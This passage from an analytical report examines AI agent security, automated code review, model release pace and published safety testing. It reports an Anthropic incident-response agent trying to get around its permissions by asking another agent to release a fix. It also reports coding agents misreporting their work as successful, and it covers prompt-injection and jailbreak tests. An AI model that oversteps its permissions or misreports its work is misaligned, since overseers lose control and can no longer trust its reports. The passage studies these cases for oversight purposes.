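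Just over half of the flaws were in the component that connects the parts of the system or in the links to messaging apps. Most of these were failures to check who was sending an instruction, which can happen in any hastily written network software. Another 77 concerned the filter that decides which commands may run. The filter tried to recognise commands from their text, and researchers found several independent ways around it, so a careful user who turned it on could have had less protection than the settings implied. A further 39 concerned isolation, which OpenClaw left to outside software.

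OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, ClawHub, was another weakness because it required no review of submitted code. Li and colleagues report that the company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%, and that later investigations raised the total to 1,184. Unlike most of the skills on GitHub that loosen oversight, people wrote these to harm whoever installed them.

The 470 advisories describe weaknesses, which did not necessarily cause harm. They also provide little evidence about copying, since a flaw in how OpenClaw identifies a message's sender has no counterpart in a lab's deployment practice. But the weaknesses make the unsupervised default more dangerous. If an outsider takes control of an agent that asks before acting, the owner may notice, whereas an agent that never asks will carry out the outsider's orders.

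### How maintainers and authorities responded

OpenClaw's maintainers took security seriously from early on, at least in the code. The January release that brought the new name contained 34 security changes and also fixed a serious flaw that let a malicious website take over a user's installation. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the fix came out shortly before the first public report of the flaw on February 3. The fix protected only people who updated promptly. The university advised turning off automatic downloads from the service that distributes OpenClaw and reviewing each package first, which guards against tampered updates but can delay genuine fixes.

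The project had too few people for this work. According to Li and colleagues, Steinberger was the only maintainer until January, and the project had no security response team even after he opened it to others. He wrote in January that it had "grown far beyond what I could maintain alone" and that he was adding maintainers. In this respect OpenClaw was a less-equipped actor, although within two months it had begun to attract the kind of attention a large company's product gets.

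Version 2.0, released at the end of August, was the largest revision. Franzen lists stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions and better auditing. An employee who wants administrator privileges has to request them from an administrator. Franzen concludes that OpenClaw increasingly has the security features that its critics wanted, "but not necessarily by default". In its own account of the release, the OpenClaw team stresses simpler installation and fewer settings during initial setup. This makes the defaults more important, because fewer new users will see the alternatives.

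Governments mainly issued advice. Zheng and colleagues report that China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, published an alert warning that OpenClaw posed serious security risks. Six official bodies, including the American agencies CISA and NSA and Australia's cyber security centre, later issued joint guidance on AI agents in general, which urged care in adopting them and set out ways to secure them.

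Such warnings are most useful to organisations with someone who can act on them. For everyone else, Zheng and colleagues wrote plain instructions and a skill that checks an OpenClaw installation and helps its owner fix the settings. Users still have to learn that the skill exists and install it. OpenClaw's maintainers could reach far more people by making the automated reviewer the default, as Anthropic did in August, but according to their current documentation, commands still run without prompts unless the user chooses otherwise.

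## Less human review of AI-written code

Permission prompts and the classifiers that replace them apply while an agent is working. Code review happens later, when someone proposes a finished change to a shared project. The proposal, called a pull request, shows which lines would change. Traditionally, a colleague reads those lines before anyone merges the change into the main version. The team can revert a merged change if it causes problems.

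AI has greatly increased the number of code changes that people have to review. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing code line by line. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Reading 30,000 changes at five minutes each would take more than 300 people a full working day.

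The reported share of AI-written code depends on what a company counts. The Decoder reports that in mid-2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, and that leadership estimated the share at over 90% with scripts and experiments included. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026). These figures don't measure how carefully anyone checks the code.

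### What Anthropic relies on instead

Wang describes the process for Claude Code itself, about 90% of which Claude writes. A typical change goes through these steps.

1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's conversation, reviews the change.
2. Once the pull request is open, automated tests run again on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
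3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate pass looks for security flaws. Unresolved findings also block the merge.
4. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
5. The merged change sits behind a switch that staff can turn off quickly. Anthropic's employees use it first, then customers on the latest version, then those on the stable version.
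6. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and fix or revert the change.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), an independent developer's commentary on Wang's article, lists billing, the automatic updater and the test configuration files among the parts that always need a person. For most other changes, the team aims to involve at most one person, who can be the change's author, so a change can meet the goal without a colleague reading it.

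From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), so the total number of bad changes may not have fallen. Claude may also have written better code by September, so the review process may not explain all of the improvement. And people revert only the problems they notice, so they may miss a subtle security flaw.

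In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, describes further controls: some entire codebases still require strict human approval, and people check a sample of automated approvals, weighted towards risky changes. A new AI reviewer can at first only post comments for a human to approve, and staff test it by trying to slip malicious changes past it. Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. They would presumably have missed the rest, which is one reason to have the later steps.

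Human approval has also stopped an agent from getting around its limits. Anthropic's incident-response agent can diagnose a fault but has no permission to release a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over Slack to release the fix. A human review step caught the attempt.

Clinton and paddo disagree about how much protection several AI reviewers provide. Clinton argues that reviewers with separate, narrow tasks "do not share biases and blindspots". paddo replies that votes from copies of one model are not independent. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same bugs. Separate conversations stop one agent from misleading another, but they don't remove weaknesses that come from the model's training.

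paddo's logs give some support to the objection. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed it, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. The evidence is rough, as paddo admits. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, one large pull request accounted for 12 of them, and some bugs may have arrived after Claude's review. Claude also decided which findings were real. It seems safe to conclude only that a second company's model can catch serious mistakes that Claude misses.

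Premise 1 therefore holds at Anthropic, which has replaced a colleague's review of the code with many other safeguards. The remaining weakness is that fewer people may understand the code when those safeguards fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental picture of the codebase.

### Why other companies let AI approve code

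Vercel, the web company behind the skills.sh directory, let an AI agent approve changes to its largest codebase. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) explain in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that human review had become a bottleneck. Pull requests waited 29 hours on average, yet people approved over half of them without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. A classifier now labels each change as high or low risk, and high-risk changes, such as those affecting payments or passwords, still need human review.

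Vercel first ran the classifier silently, then showed its labels to engineers, and only then let low-risk changes skip review. It had decided in advance to end the trial if reverts exceeded three times their usual rate. Vercel reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway. At the latter rate, 671 changes would produce between two and three reverts on average, with about a 7% chance of none. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The trial therefore doesn't show that skipping review was safer, but it makes a large increase in reverts unlikely for changes of this kind.

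Intercom, which makes customer-service software, describes a similar case in *AI is approving our pull requests*. Its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling research and development productivity within a year, and human review was an obstacle. AI now approves over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. The system does not approve large changes, and it records its reasons for auditors. The engineer remains responsible for watching the change go live.

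Intercom also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. This comparison is weak evidence for automated approval because it concerns who wrote the code, not who reviewed it. Agents drive 93% of the company's pull requests, so the few that people still write are probably unusual and perhaps harder. The 35% fall in downtime from faulty code while deployments doubled is more persuasive, although people were still approving most changes.

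A third company, Customer.io, has AI approve over 60% of pull requests. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* stresses the time engineers used to lose to waiting. The median wait was 3.5 hours before the new system and is 33 minutes for changes that AI approves.

Neither Vercel nor Intercom names a frontier lab's example as a reason for cutting review. Both say that review takes up more of their engineers' time as agents write more code. Their posts also advertise the companies' engineering, so they may leave out other reasons. But Vercel published its results six months before Wang's article, and its classifier ran on Google's Gemini, so it is very unlikely to have been following Anthropic's published method. Influence has also run the other way, since Clinton cites Intercom's results in support of Anthropic's approach.

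Some small companies also relied heavily on AI-written code before Anthropic did. Huxiu reports that AI had generated 95% of the code at about a quarter of the startups in the winter 2025 group of Y Combinator, an American startup investor. The Decoder puts Anthropic's own share in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The labs' models made this possible, but the startups could not yet have been copying the labs' own practice.

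The clearest sign of a lab's direct influence is a developer's decision to copy its safeguards. paddo already had most of the layers that Wang describes, and decided to add two more after reading the article. One was a limit on the number of review rounds, which Anthropic introduced after a single pull request went through more than 50 overnight. The other was to test AI reviewers on past incidents before changing them. This is only one developer, however, and most of paddo's projects have no human reviewer, whereas Anthropic still has people review its riskiest code.

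Other projects have become stricter about AI-written code. According to Huxiu, the programming language Zig bans AI-generated contributions. The operating system Linux accepts them, but a person has to review the code, take responsibility for it and disclose the use of AI.

### Buying the approval process

Anthropic now sells a version of its own process through Claude Ship, a service launched in November 2026 whose agents can review pull requests, fix problems and approve changes. The company has warned that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues" (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*).

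One component, described in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, lets a team set how many people must approve changes to each part of its code and where Claude may approve them. The sample policy is cautious. It requires two people for every change, doesn't let Claude approve any, and starts in a trial mode that reports decisions without enforcing them. But the documentation lists ways a change can merge without review. The team may forget to make the check compulsory on GitHub. If the policy requires only one person, the author may count as that person. If it requires nobody, a change written by a bot can merge without any person looking at it. Claude can also approve a change that no AI reviewer has examined, unless the team makes approval depend on a review.

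Automated approvals also can't consider test results, so Anthropic tells teams to make tests a separate requirement. Its training material for teams that adopt AI review also tells them to require approval from a designated owner of the code. The product doesn't come with employees to try each version first or an on-call engineer to watch the release. A firm can therefore switch on automated approval and neglect the tests, the staged release or a way to revert changes, whereas auto mode always comes with its classifier. This makes premise 3 plausible for code review, though the product is too new for anyone to know how often this happens.

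Price could also encourage partial adoption, because skipping review costs nothing at first. A review by Anthropic's AI reviewer generally costs $15–25, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, so a firm with 100 pull requests a week would pay about $1,500–2,500. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, paid less, averaging $1.19 per review across 131,246 reviews in a month. Vercel's classifier costs about five cents per assessment, but it only sorts changes by risk.

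### Review in public projects

Public projects show ordinary practice in a way that company blogs don't. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent-written pull requests merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026. The projects belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, a low bar. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of the pull requests. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 38% and 51%.

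| Agent | Human reviewer | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes |

The differences between agents are uncertain because some groups may be very small. Cursor's 87.5%, for example, could come from as few as eight pull requests. The 44.3% may overstate the share that nobody read, because the person directing the agent could have read the code before opening the pull request. Vercel also found that having a named reviewer doesn't prove the code was read carefully.

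Review may also become less thorough as the volume of AI-written code grows. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which reviewers who saw more AI-written pull requests raised their approval rate from 30.1% to 36.8% and left 22% fewer comments on the code. Buenahora works for a company that sells engineering tools and doesn't name the study, so the figures need checking against the original. If they are right, compulsory human review may protect a firm less than it thinks, much as permission prompts do at the firms whose staff approve them by habit.

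Amplifying also recorded how often the changes touched tests, with shares from 17.5% for Jules to 40.8% for Codex. These shares don't show whether a project ran tests before merging, so they can't show whether maintainers skip review mainly where tests protect them, or whether unreviewed code causes more defects where tests are missing. Both comparisons are needed to assess premises 3 and 4.

People catch many of an agent's mistakes before a pull request exists. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of friction in 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 code repositories. About 90% of the episodes took extra effort or reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. Only 9.33% of episodes were visibly resolved in the logs, and in 91.49% of those the user had to correct the agent explicitly.

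That last figure overstates how much depends on people. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer objected, so their data leave out mistakes that a test or another agent caught first, as well as mistakes that nobody noticed. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for instance by calling it successful when it wasn't. This result is more useful for code review, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will miss some of these cases. Automated tests are a better safeguard against them than rereading the summary.

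### Human sign-off at Amazon

Amazon reportedly added a human check after an incident, though some headlines oversimplified the story. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail division had called a meeting about recent outages. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The meeting notes reportedly listed among the causes uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" (Tom's Hardware, *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*). According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document, and someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

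Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers using AI. It says AI-written code caused none of the outages and that only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon does say it made a different change after an earlier interruption to its cloud service involving its coding agent, Kiro. It made peer review mandatory for production access, meaning access to the systems that customers use. It attributes the incident to misconfigured access controls, which it says could occur with any developer tool. The added human review therefore controls access and doesn't involve reading AI-written code line by line. Amazon is also far better equipped than most companies. A small firm might not be able to trace an outage to its cause so precisely, or have a second engineer available to approve access.

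### People who can't read the code

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for accepting AI-written code with little inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term now also covers people with no programming background who build whole applications by conversation, on platforms such as Bolt and Replit. These people could never have reviewed the code themselves, so no human review was removed. They can try out the application and ask the agent whether it is secure, but they have little to check the answer against. They also don't need to know how a frontier lab reviews code to start working this way, since the platforms sell the ability to build software without reading the code.

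Many of them do get working software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used models to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions that changed code, 34% of those by people in software jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% of those by people in other occupations. A session counted as a verified success if the person apparently did what they set out to do and the record contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. The rates of at least partial success were 89% for people in software jobs and 88% for the others.

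Knowledge of the problem mattered more than occupation. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a program for reconciling accounts must enforce. The next table gives rates for all kinds of work, adjusted for task differences.

| Outcome | Novices at the task | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
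| Gave up with no code written, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

None of these measures covers security. An application that exposes every customer's address could still pass its tests and satisfy its owner. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone later used the software. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. The figure is worrying, but the audit had no comparison group, and conventional software often has vulnerabilities too.

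Premise 4 depends largely on what the person builds and what they would have used otherwise. If the accountant writes a private script to replace a complicated spreadsheet, mistakes can still cause serious problems, but strangers can't reach the script over the internet. A shop owner who builds a public booking site takes a larger risk if they would otherwise have used an established booking service with its own security staff. If they would otherwise have hired a careless freelancer, the AI-built site may be no worse.

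Anthropic gives its non-technical staff some protection against this problem. When they build applications, automated prompts steer them towards an internal hosting platform, where the security team can see the software. The shop owner gets similar protection only if the company hosting the site provides it.

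## Release pace and published safety testing

The deployment practice considered here is releasing new models often. The matching safeguard is testing each model before release for dangerous abilities and for how well it refuses harmful requests.

### How often developers release models

The table lists the main models that six developers released up to February 2026, leaving out minor updates and smaller models.

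| Developer | Main models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | 2 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Opus 4.1 (August), Opus 4.5 (November), Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-4.6 (September), GLM-4.7 (December), GLM-5 (February 2026) | 2 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025), K2 Thinking (November), K2.5 (January 2026) | 3 months |
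| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025), V3.1 (August), V3.2 (December) | 5 months |
| Mistral | Large 2 (July 2024), Large 3 (December 2025) | 16 months |

The average time between releases depends partly on how developers name their models. Opus 4.1 was a modest upgrade that Anthropic could have released without a new number, and Mistral released several smaller models between its two large ones. Still, Z.ai and Moonshot roughly matched the labs' pace, while DeepSeek took about twice as long and Mistral far longer. This spread suggests that smaller developers don't all follow the labs' schedule.

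The first half of 2026 is a better test, because Anthropic sped up. It released five models in about four months: Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 during the same period. Z.ai did not speed up with it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dates that model to June 16. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, so the gap between its models was still about two months. Z.ai may have wanted to go faster but been unable to, since American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to the most advanced chips.

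Z.ai also has its own reasons to release often. According to CAISI, it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, so investors valued the company at about 600 times that revenue because they expected it to grow. Z.ai plans a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money, and releasing new models regularly presumably helps.

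Competition for attention adds to the pressure. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, writes that Chinese open-weight developers have taken every opportunity for easy marketing wins over the past year or two. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.2 to its coding subscribers on a Saturday, an unusual day for a release, shortly after the US government had restricted Fable 5. Lambert thinks Z.ai wanted to take advantage of complaints that Anthropic was hostile to open science. If so, Anthropic's troubles influenced the release date, but Z.ai was not copying Anthropic's schedule.

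How soon a follower catches up may matter more than how often it releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking abilities of open-weight models with those of closed ones, which only their developers can run. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So if a lab finds that its new model can break into common software, the makers of that software have less time to fix it before anyone can download a similar model.

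### What developers publish about their testing

The most systematic comparison of developers' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies, and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. Each company's overall grade is the average of its domain grades.

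Risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing before release, is the domain closest to the matching safeguard.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Published safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
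| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No | No |

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to a grade boundary that the index's text lists it as a C+ in one place. Only 0.23 points separate Z.ai and xAI, which are on either side of the pass mark. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is much larger and harder to dismiss.

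However, low grades are partly a result of not answering the survey. All three companies that failed were among the four that didn't answer it. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that doesn't answer also gives the reviewers less to credit on other indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe, so a developer could test its models thoroughly and still lose marks for disagreeing with that call. Both indicators fall under information sharing, so they affect the overall grades more than the risk assessment grades.

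The index also shows that ample resources don't guarantee testing. xAI is an American company with enormous computing resources, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. One reviewer described "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including no data on whether its models can do AI research. xAI has published a safety framework, but the framework has no procedure for deciding on release once a model crosses a danger threshold. That makes xAI a closer match for decoupling than a company that publishes no framework.

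Premise 1, that the labs pair the practice with a safeguard, is only partly true. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test for dangerous abilities and use outside testers. But none of the nine companies ran human uplift trials on the models in the index. These trials compare how well people carry out a harmful task with and without the model. The reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review of the companies' own evaluations, and in some cases the companies pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after its employees had used the model widely. A small developer that copied the labs' practices and safeguards exactly would have the same gaps.

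The Future of Life Institute reports that four leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Safety evaluations of agents

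Tests of a model don't cover everything that can go wrong with an agent, because they leave out the harness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records what the developers of 30 leading agents had published about them by the end of 2025. The researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents and no third-party testing for 23. Across eight safety topics, such as isolation and known incidents, 135 of the 240 entries were blank.

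Only four agents, all from frontier labs, had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a summary from the team that led the research, reports that 13 of the 30 agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy and that only four of those 13 had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. If these are the same four, no highly autonomous agent from outside those labs had a published evaluation.

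Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, one of the index's case studies, works at level 4 or 5 on the five-level autonomy scale and needs no further approval once a user has given it a task. ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4 and asks before sensitive steps such as paying. Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, but the index's researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet and no outside tests. Security researchers found several prompt-injection weaknesses in Comet during 2025. Comet seems to show both the deployment practice and the missing safeguard, but it has more freedom than ChatGPT Agent, so Perplexity can't simply have copied OpenAI's settings.

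Almost all the agents built outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so their developers benefit from the labs' tests of the model even if they run none themselves. Those tests don't cover the tools and permissions that the developers add. Tests of one OpenClaw-based product suggested that these can make an agent easier to exploit even when the model stays the same.

A developer with a blank entry may still have run tests. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had a security firm try to break into its agent product but published neither the method nor the results. The researchers used only public information and say they may have missed internal evaluations. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 drew substantive comments. Some developers may have kept tests private, perhaps because the results were embarrassing or would help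 attackers, while others may have had nothing to add.

The index covers mainly popular products, so it also can't show whether premise 3 holds for smaller developers. They might test less because they have fewer staff, or they might build agents for narrow jobs that need less testing.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

Outsiders can test a model when its developer publishes few safety results, and open-weight models are easy to obtain. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or refusal of harmful requests, and several organisations then ran their own tests.

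The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it.

CAISI's results are more mixed. It downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and sent it 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known wording meant to get past refusals. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, though far more than the American ones. But it refused none of ten long tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

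The two sets of results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled CAISI's exploit tasks, which had no stated harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to respond much more to a request's stated purpose than to what the resulting work could do. Refusing every such task would hinder legitimate security work, because security staff write exploits to prove that a flaw needs fixing. A lab that runs its own model can deal with this by checking who its customers are, but a developer gives up that option when it publishes the weights.

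CAISI also tested whether hostile text in emails, calendar entries or documents could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. None of the 31 publicly known attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

These results are some of the best evidence that a company can do safety work without disclosing it. A model is unlikely to refuse most malicious requests and resist dozens of attacks by accident, so Z.ai probably trained it to do so and checked the results. The model could also have picked up some of this behaviour from text written by other companies' models. Either way, Z.ai's F for risk assessment reflects the available evidence more than the model's behaviour.

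CAISI tested the American models with their developers' protections switched on, since that is how the public gets them, but it did not test Z.ai's own online service, which may have further protections. The comparison suits a user who downloads GLM-5.2, but it may be unfair to Z.ai as the operator of a service. The safeguards in a downloaded model are also weaker than these results suggest, because whoever runs the weights can remove them. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, a company can repair a model that it hosts itself.

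Premise 4 depends on what attackers would otherwise have used. In CAISI's set of 285 hacking puzzles, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 solved 39% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which people could already download, solved an estimated 32%, so an attacker who switched from it to GLM-5.2 would have gained a modest amount. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model often completed the early stages of long attacks but never finished one in the main test. Defenders also benefit. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach.

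### The two-week delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. Axios reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to run tests and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking tests, though it had published none for GLM-5.2.

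Z.ai's restriction looks like a short version of one Anthropic imposed four months earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had anything similar. Z.ai may have taken the idea from Anthropic, though a company worried about a dangerous model could easily think of a delay on its own. Either way, Z.ai moved towards the labs' safeguards. But its restriction expired after two weeks, while OpenAI and Anthropic still require registration for their models most capable of writing exploits. A two-week delay helps defenders only with flaws they can find and fix almost immediately.

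Anthropic researchers then tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its protections most of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, so independent replication would be valuable. However, the finding is consistent with CAISI's results for the previous model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

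A fast release schedule makes outside testing less useful. CAISI dated its report on GLM-5.2 July 8, about three weeks after the release, and Z.ai announced the next model 37 days later. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on September 17, again about three weeks after the weights became available. Three weeks is quick for a careful evaluation, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Outside tests can still warn users and influence the next version, but they could affect the release only if they took place during a delay like the one Z.ai introduced in August.

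*GLM-5.3*'s developer left much of the safety testing to others, but at least one report on an open-weight model, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes more testing before release. It includes the developer's own risk evaluation and refers to a third-party assessment. The report rates the risk of losing control of the model as limited, based on audits of whether the model attempts things like evading oversight when it has the chance. It also argues that Beam gives nobody a new ability to do harm with chemistry, because its knowledge of the subject is about the same as that of other open-weight models. This argument is reasonable for one release, but it makes the acceptable level of risk depend on what other developers have already released.

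### Relaxing safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones

Frontier labs use similar reasoning in their own policies, so the labs and less careful developers can influence each other. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. At least six of the frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what rival models already pose.

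OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

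Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards in a similar situation, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. The company's first policy, from 2023, had allowed this only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments, but Anthropic broadened the provision in October 2024.

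The other four policies are less direct. Google DeepMind may adjust how securely it guards a model if public models with weaker security can do much the same things. Meta counts a model as critically dangerous only if a particular catastrophe would not happen without it. Microsoft and Amazon compare the help a model gives with the help people can get from existing tools. Microsoft explicitly includes open-weight models among those tools.

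There is a sensible idea behind these clauses. If anyone can download a model that helps with a certain attack, a lab that refuses the same help may inconvenience honest customers without stopping many attackers. Williams and colleagues accept that comparing risk with a baseline is often appropriate. Their objection is to using a competitor's model as the baseline, because a lab would have to establish three things before it could safely relax anything:

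1. The competitor's model really is as capable. Labs find it hard to measure even their own models, and a rival's published scores may be incomplete or exaggerated.
2. Its safeguards really are weaker. Companies keep some protections secret, and different methods can achieve the same result.
3. Lowering the lab's own safeguards would not add much to the total risk.

Outside tests such as CAISI's could help with the first two, at least for open-weight models. The third is harder because, for deliberate misuse, it requires that attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually all hold. A criminal may never have heard of the most permissive model, or may lack the equipment to run it.

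The harm from an accident depends partly on the number of users. Suppose that a fault seriously harms one user in a million. A small developer with a million users would harm about one person, whereas a lab with 500 million users that removed the same protection would harm about 500, however careless the small developer was. The risk of losing control of a model can also add up across models. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and adding a second like it roughly doubles the total chance.

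Even accurate judgements could lower standards over time. One reckless developer might lead several others to relax their standards at once, or each company might accept an increase in risk that looks trivial by itself. If six companies in turn each raised the total risk by 5%, it would rise by 34% overall (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34).

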